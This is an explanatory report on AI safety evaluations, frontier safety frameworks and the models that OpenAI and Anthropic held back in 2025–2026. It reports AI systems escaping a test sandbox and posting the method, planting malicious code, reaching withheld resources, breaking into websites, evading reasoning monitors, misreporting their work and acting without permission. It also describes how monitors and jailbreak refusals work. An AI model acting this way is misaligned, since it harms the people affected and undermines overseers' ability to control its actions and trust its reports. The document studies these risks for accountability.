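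*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, where an agent meets a warning or a restriction during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, so these tests made the models look more dangerous than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and the results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Knowing the purpose may also explain the Fable 5.2 result, since the added line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark.

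In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They investigated AISI's own incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people. When they recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the suspicion may be the reason for it.

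One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each carry out the next step with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests. The monitoring system flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra, such as using a password without permission, against 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was about as large when OpenAI left out the runs in which either model had mentioned a test. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it suspected a test, although a model can suspect one without writing it down. Everyday coding tasks also seldom give a model the opportunity to do severe harm, which is when a developer most needs to know how it will behave.

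### When test scores exaggerate the danger

Tests can also err in the other direction, particularly when they measure knowledge but the danger depends on what people can do with it. By 2025 the best models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such models helped people with almost no laboratory experience do the work by hand.

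The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI models. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

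The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

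The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic increase in what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, but a modest increase remains quite likely.

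The trial did not include trained biologists, who might make better use of a model's advice, or the much stronger models of late 2026. Its results also don't apply to Astra's cyber tests, because Astra carried out the attacks itself and nobody had to turn its advice into skilled manual work. In biology, though, a developer that relies only on written tests could withhold a model over help that novices can't use. OpenAI classified Astra as High in biology largely because of such tests, so it left open the possibility that laboratory studies would overturn the classification.

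## Company rules for withholding a model

OpenAI classified Astra under rules it had written. Other developers have published similar rules, usually called frontier safety frameworks, which describe what the company will do if a model becomes able to cause severe harm. They are the closest thing the industry has to a promise to withhold a dangerous model. Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

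### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Before OpenAI releases a model that might cross a threshold for such harm, its staff run automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study. If it has, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, how well the planned safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

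The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. A safety committee of the board can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, though it may summarise or redact them.

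Anthropic ties its decisions less closely to individual releases. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. Company experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or release. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of any model released between reports that is significantly more capable than its predecessors.

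The two executives must share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission. Normally neither has to approve the decision, but both must if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little marginal risk.

Anthropic can redact the public version of a Risk Report but must disclose the redactions, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". It also contains a review by Claude, which isn't independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions hide information that matters for judging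 the risk. The Trust can request one in other cases, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't block a release.

Google DeepMind's framework centres on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that starts with early-warning tests, continues with a broader analysis of the model's abilities and includes an explicit judgment on whether the risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, a designated internal body has to approve a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) before any broad release.

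The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. It raised the standard of protection against theft for models that people could misuse, to cover threats from insiders and well-funded non-state groups, and added a section on governance. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tighter security but calls the governance section thin, and finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment with limited external accountability.

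### Thresholds for release and thresholds for training

OpenAI has two levels of threshold in each of the areas it tracks.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Does the same to hardened targets, with unknown flaws or new kinds of attack |
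| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI rates a model High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse. The company may keep developing a High model if it protects the model against theft, but may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale.

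A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards while developing it, whether or not it plans to release it. Withholding a model that coaches novices in making a known poison removes most of the danger. But a model that can defeat hardened systems might break out of the developer's own, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident, or be stolen.

For all three areas, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This is the strictest rule in the document, but OpenAI writes the standard itself. The 2025 text contains pages of controls for High models and none for Critical ones, because OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. When Astra approached the Critical level in August 2026,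 OpenAI was still working to strengthen its monitoring, alignment and containment "across all stages of the training process". A company that sets the standard when it already has a finished model to release will be tempted to choose a standard it can already meet.

Anthropic has four thresholds: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and automated research. It considers the last threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers it crossed if AI progress runs at double the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation and in a way that looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling is demanding because it means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve by a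 factor of 9 in a year, as in Anthropic's example, they would have to improve by a factor of 81.

It is a close call whether Anthropic has reached that threshold. METR found that the company's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in pace, but the threshold concerns AI abilities as a whole, so much depends on how Anthropic interprets it. In July, Anthropic settled a disputed case in the less restrictive direction, deciding that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

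### What became of the promise to stop

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May of that year, still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

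Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now lists both Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for all frontier developers, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If a model could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong case that such a team could not steal the model or get round its safeguards. Anthropic itself promises to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of its models, and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats.

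Anthropic says it gave up its unconditional promise because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the careless ones would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise before it was forced to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

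The remaining promise depends on competitors. It applies only to models that cross the threshold for automated research, so a model that is dangerous only in biology would not trigger it.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
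| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong case that the risk is contained | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor with such a model cannot make that case | No specific promise to delay |

People who fear a race worry most about the last situation, and the first may seldom arise. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and a clarification in April 2026 made explicit that it may, though a company needs no policy to be allowed to pause.

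OpenAI's framework still contains its rule to halt, but if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

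These conditions limit the damage. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60 per cent. OpenAI could then relax its safeguards, but they would still have to stop more than 60 per cent. If every developer adopted the same clause, standards could sink only to just above those of the least careful developer, but that developer may have no rules at all.

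Google DeepMind reasons similarly about security. ConductAtlas reports that the company expects its security measures to deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too. That is true, since a thief who wants a dangerous model will steal it from whichever company guards it worst, but it also gives each company a reason to wait for the others to act first.

### Twelve frameworks compared

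*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, gave each company a score on each criterion, along with the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

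Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. To check whether the standard was impossible to meet, the researchers also calculated the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every best existing practice |
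|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which a company could improve without any scientific breakthrough. It could decide who may veto a release, for example, and banks and airlines have assigned similar authority for decades. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described a role like chief risk officer in detail.

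Stelling and colleagues also found that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies wrote of "severe" or "acceptable" risk without giving conditions an outsider could measure. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody had listed in advance, which is a serious gap if the first truly dangerous system is of an unexpected kind. For important steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider". The researchers concluded that the frameworks are better for improving a company's own practice than for letting outsiders hold it to account.

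The percentages need some caution because they depend partly on judgment and measure whether a commitment exists on paper, not whether it is a good one or whether the company keeps it. A careful company with a vague document would score badly. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and others, so a company with a different idea of good risk management would lose points. The comparison between companies is more informative than the absolute scores because every company faced the same criteria. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores are also for versions of their documents that they have since replaced.

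METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, lists the same twelve companies. Besides the developers already named, they include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and the American start-up Magic. The list has no Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, and it also omits Mistral in France. A developer may have rules it hasn't published, and Z.AI has since helped to write a framework for open-weight models. But several of the missing companies publish their models' weights, so for them a rule could work only before release.

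### Who can change the rules and who can enforce them

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's rules, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on changes and leadership decides, as it does on releases, though the board can reverse the decision. A chief executive who wants to release a model can therefore also change the rule that prevents it, unless the board objects.

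Companies change these rules often. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026, and Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework in just under two years. Many changes improved or clarified the rules, as when Anthropic gave the Trust its power to request outside reviews in April 2026. Others made the rules easier to satisfy. In May 2025, Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, not from an employee stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable, but the change also spared Anthropic the cost of the protection.

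Anthropic and OpenAI both let employees report suspected violations, and Anthropic protects them from retaliation when they do. About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside firm to check whether it has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Anthropic calls its framework voluntary, and nothing in it gives an outsider the power to stop a release.

The law has begun to change this. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such fines also give companies a reason to promise less, because doing so reduces their risk of being fined.

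Legal requirements can also broaden the risks a company's rules cover. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) said that this document explains how its practices match new laws in California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Persuasion and harmful manipulation are not identical categories, but legal requirements probably led OpenAI to return to a subject it had dropped by choice.

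### Whether a flexible rule is a constraint

The companies have good reasons to revise their rules. Anthropic at first had to evaluate its models every three months, and found that this led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. Its early policy also fixed technical details that later research made obsolete, such as how much computing power to spend on bringing out a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that safety will increasingly depend on safeguards that work in the real world, and nobody can list those years ahead. A rule that named a particular scoring program might have forbidden the better check that OpenAI added when it tested Astra.

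These arguments support changing how a company measures danger, but they don't show that it should be free to change what it does once it has found danger. A company could update its tests every month and still promise not to release a model that failed them. Only the argument about competitors supports weakening that promise, and it is convincing only if a developer that stops alone achieves little.

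Critics reply that a rule matters most when the company has a lot to lose by obeying it, which is also when the company will most want to rewrite it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, makes a related complaint. The commentary credits the new version with a more sensible structure and with taking misalignment during internal use seriously, but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. On this view, OpenAI could declare almost any safeguards sufficient without rewriting the rule.

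Critics are right that such rules cannot hold back a company determined to break them, but they can still make that harder. Anthropic's board has to approve any new version of its rules, and the company has to publish it and record what has changed, so employees, journalists and rivals can see which promises have gone. Stelling and colleagues consider such records important because, without them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. But Anthropic need only publish a new version by the day it takes effect, which could be the day it releases a model that it would have had to withhold under the old one. Requiring a few months' notice before any change that loosens the rules would prevent this and leave the company free to improve its tests.

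A company can also hold back when no rule requires it to, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a broader promise than the policy contains. He believes AI can be built safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Only Anthropic could determine whether that condition had been met.

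Amodei does not think voluntary measures are enough, and the same essay outlines legislation that would bind every frontier developer. He proposes, among other things, a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the overall pace of AI development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company thinks this may be needed in addition to policies meant to stop the release of dangerous models.

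## Models that developers held back in 2025 and 2026

A company's decisions about a finished model are better evidence of its intentions than its written rules. Between July 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly held back at least four models, or parts of them, for safety reasons. OpenAI had planned to give one of the models away. Each of the other three was more capable than anything its developer was selling at the time.

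### The open-weight model that OpenAI delayed

In July 2025 OpenAI was about to publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), the model was supposed to match o3-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. On 11 July, a few days before the planned release, chief executive Sam Altman announced that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests, especially in "high-risk areas". He did not report any specific danger.

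OpenAI was more cautious than usual because it could not reverse the release. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote, as AINews reported. Aidan Clark, who led the research, called the model phenomenal but said it "can't be deprecated", or retired, the way a hosted model can.

This was the model's second delay, and Altman set no new date. OpenAI published it on 5 August under the name gpt-oss, about three weeks later than planned. Before the release, the company retrained a copy to be as good as possible at biological and hacking tasks, since anyone with the weights could try the same. Even this copy did worse than o3, a model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold.

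The delay did OpenAI little harm. It was giving the model away, so it lost no sales, although rivals such as the Chinese company Moonshot AI were publishing strong open models in the meantime and may have attracted some of the developers who were waiting. The tests also went well, so we can't tell from this case what OpenAI would have done with a model that failed them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

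Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but said it would not offer the model to the general public. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let attackers remotely crash any computer running it. Anthropic found this flaw and several others by running the model 1,000 times, which cost a total of $20,000 in computing. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined two to four flaws at a time to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

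Anthropic also had trouble controlling the model. Its researchers had asked an early version to try to escape from an isolated test environment and send a message to one of them, Sam Bowman. It did both, but then posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. During internal use, Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. It sometimes gained access to resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. The worst incidents involved early versions, and Anthropic considered the final one less reckless than its predecessors. But the final version was also much better at hacking, so a rare lapse could do more damage.

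Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software access to the model. Eleven of them, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Apple, worked directly with Anthropic in the Project Glasswing programme. They were to find and repair flaws before attackers could get a model with similar abilities. Anthropic donated $100 million in credits for this work, enough for roughly 5,000 searches like the one that found the OpenBSD flaw. It allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity, and urged them not to use it where a reckless action could do harm that would be hard to reverse.

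Outsiders could check only part of the evidence. OpenBSD's developers had fixed their flaw, so Anthropic could describe it in detail, but 99 per cent of the flaws still had no fix, and publishing those would have helped attackers. In tests on the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, Mythos Preview built a working attack 72 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best previous model, did so less than 1 per cent of the time. But these attacks got through only one of the browser's several layers of protection, and most used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. Without those two flaws, Mythos Preview usually made only partial progress.

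Understanding AI found Anthropic's case credible but suspected that safety was not the only motive. Anthropic was short of computing power. Its annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion in mid-February to $30 billion in early April, and it had already cut customers' usage limits at busy times. Mythos was "very expensive for us to serve", according to what appears to be a leaked draft of the announcement, and Anthropic charged five times as much for it as for Opus 4.6. Keeping the model from the public also made it harder for competitors to learn from it. Competitors had needed only months to copy the main ideas behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

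Anthropic must have had some reason besides a shortage of computing power for withholding Mythos Preview from the general public, because a company that only wanted to save computing power would be unlikely to give away $100 million worth of it. Anthropic also shared the model with some competitors, including its partners Google and Microsoft. But if it could not have served the general public anyway, it lost little by withholding the model. That possibility makes Mythos Preview weak evidence that Anthropic would give up a product it could sell.

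Anthropic set no date for a general release and continued to restrict some of its models. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) notes that on 1 September it launched Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone but reserved Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had picked. Two days later OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the company said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. The public therefore had access to a model of at least comparable general ability within about five months of the Mythos announcement, though OpenAI also restricted some of its model's hacking ability.

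Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose restrictions users can remove, trailed the best closed models by six or seven months. If the lag in cybersecurity is that long, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have been expected in October or November 2026.

### Astra's delay and restricted release

OpenAI slowed development before it suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The pause included some of the training of Astra, which had played no part in the break-in but was being trained on the same kind of infrastructure.

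| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned training run remained on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new safety and security requirements |
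| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Began to release Astra, with its strongest cyber functions restricted |
| Late September | Paused training of its most advanced models again |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), published before OpenAI had finished evaluating Astra, called the delay possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for similar reasons in April, but that model was already finished, whereas OpenAI also delayed training and internal research. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra.

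OpenAI spent much of the delay improving its monitoring. It had previously monitored the internal work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. In the new system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or unauthorised access. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

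This puts the burden of proof on those who want the work to continue. It could still leave an agent running for up to an hour after the system first detects suspicious activity, which is a long time for software that can attempt many attacks at once. OpenAI therefore gave the publicly released version a monitor that can stop such activity automatically.

The safeguards were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers, so a company running its models on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more to monitor them. Moving research to more secure systems added further costs and delays, and a significant number of projects were still on hold on 18 August. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". A company that had monitored its agents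 properly all along would have lost less time in August.

Anthropic maintained that its own safety measures were sound enough to continue without slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the disagreement could put their releases on different schedules.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be at the Critical level. This is only a rough measure of the delay, because ordinary testing would have taken some of that time and the training pause had begun earlier. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days".

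OpenAI continued to withhold Astra's most advanced hacking abilities from nearly everyone. At first only a small group of testers could use them, and OpenAI planned to extend access to vetted security teams. The Next Web (2026) reported that the public version refuses to write even demonstration attacks, and that companies' staff can't use the model until an administrator turns it on. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made five attempts would still have about a 36 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate filters and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

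The restrictions also made Astra less useful to defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work and tasks unrelated to security. The company had a commercial reason to avoid this. According to Fortune (2026), it regarded sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

OpenAI also released Astra knowing that monitoring the model's written reasoning had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. However, the evasion came mostly from experiments in which researchers had asked for it, and Astra broke security rules less often than Sol in OpenAI's other tests.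 OpenAI judged that the model's better behaviour and the added safeguards were enough to release it, though another developer could reasonably have waited longer.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Astra's successor was due less than two months later. OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but on 28 September it confirmed it would not release the model. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But in internal tests it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, not always telling users honestly what it had or had not done. It was also worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

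These faults make each other worse. A user can close an account that an agent opened by mistake, but if an agent goes beyond its instructions and then gives a false report, the user may not know there is anything to correct.

The second fault was closely related to what made the model useful. GPT-6.1 had become more persistent, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to balance keeping a model within its instructions against "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. The long-running model that OpenAI paused in July had been too persistent in the same way. Training a model to stop more often may make it safer but too unhelpful for people to want to use.

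News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or only delayed it. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called it a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would concentrate on making future models safer. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a summary of the Journal's report, adds that OpenAI would keep using the same base model (the product of pre-training) for research. If the summary is right, OpenAI abandoned one finished version but kept the base model, which was the most expensive part of the work.

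OpenAI gave up an October launch, but the timing was good. Customers had been able to use GPT-6 Astra for only a few weeks, so OpenAI still had a new product to sell. Releasing another unreliable agent would also have risked its reputation. OpenAI had recently admitted that its agents had entered an Australian health statistics site and American government websites without authorisation, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The week before the cancellation, it had paused training of its most advanced models until it was "confident that we have additional safeguards". Its president was due to attend a White House meeting on AI the day after the cancellation.

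Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but did not want such decisions left to OpenAI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that people debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford was glad that a company would stop a release over failed tests, but called for independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had decided. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought slowing down was beside the point and wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

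Baronchelli's comparison with brakes is right about the decision, but brakes have to meet legal standards, and an outside inspector can test them. OpenAI itself set the standard when it said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar". Baronchelli acknowledged that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders also can't tell whether GPT-6.1 narrowly missed the standard or failed it badly.

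GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that the model had stricter cyber safeguards, which could hinder some legitimate security research.

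The new model still had some of its predecessor's problem with honesty. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention something that had kept it from doing its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that made these omissions much rarer. Failing to mention a missing file is less serious than concealing an unauthorised action, but both leave the user with a false belief about what the agent has done. OpenAI was evidently prepared to release a model with some dishonesty of this kind, so its standard for GPT-6.1 must have been about how much dishonesty the model showed, or how serious it was.

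### Dangerous abilities and bad behaviour

The developers held these models back for different reasons, and the reason affected what they did with them.

| Model | Main concern | What the developer withheld | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Unfinished tests before an irreversible release | The whole model | About three weeks beyond the planned date |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking by users, and occasional reckless actions | General access, while about 50 organisations could use it | No end date |
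| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking, by users or by the model itself | Some training and internal use, then the strongest cyber functions | 27 days until the first release, with functions still restricted afterwards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission | The whole model | For good, but a successor came out 50 days later |

If the main danger is what people could do with a model, the developer can limit access to people it trusts. For example, a model that finds flaws in Linux is useful to the people who maintain Linux but dangerous if criminals can use it. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to their models that were best at hacking. Restricting a model's strongest cyber functions has become an established way to release it, though the complaint in the blog post on Astra that "every lab now has a model you can't use" is an exaggeration.

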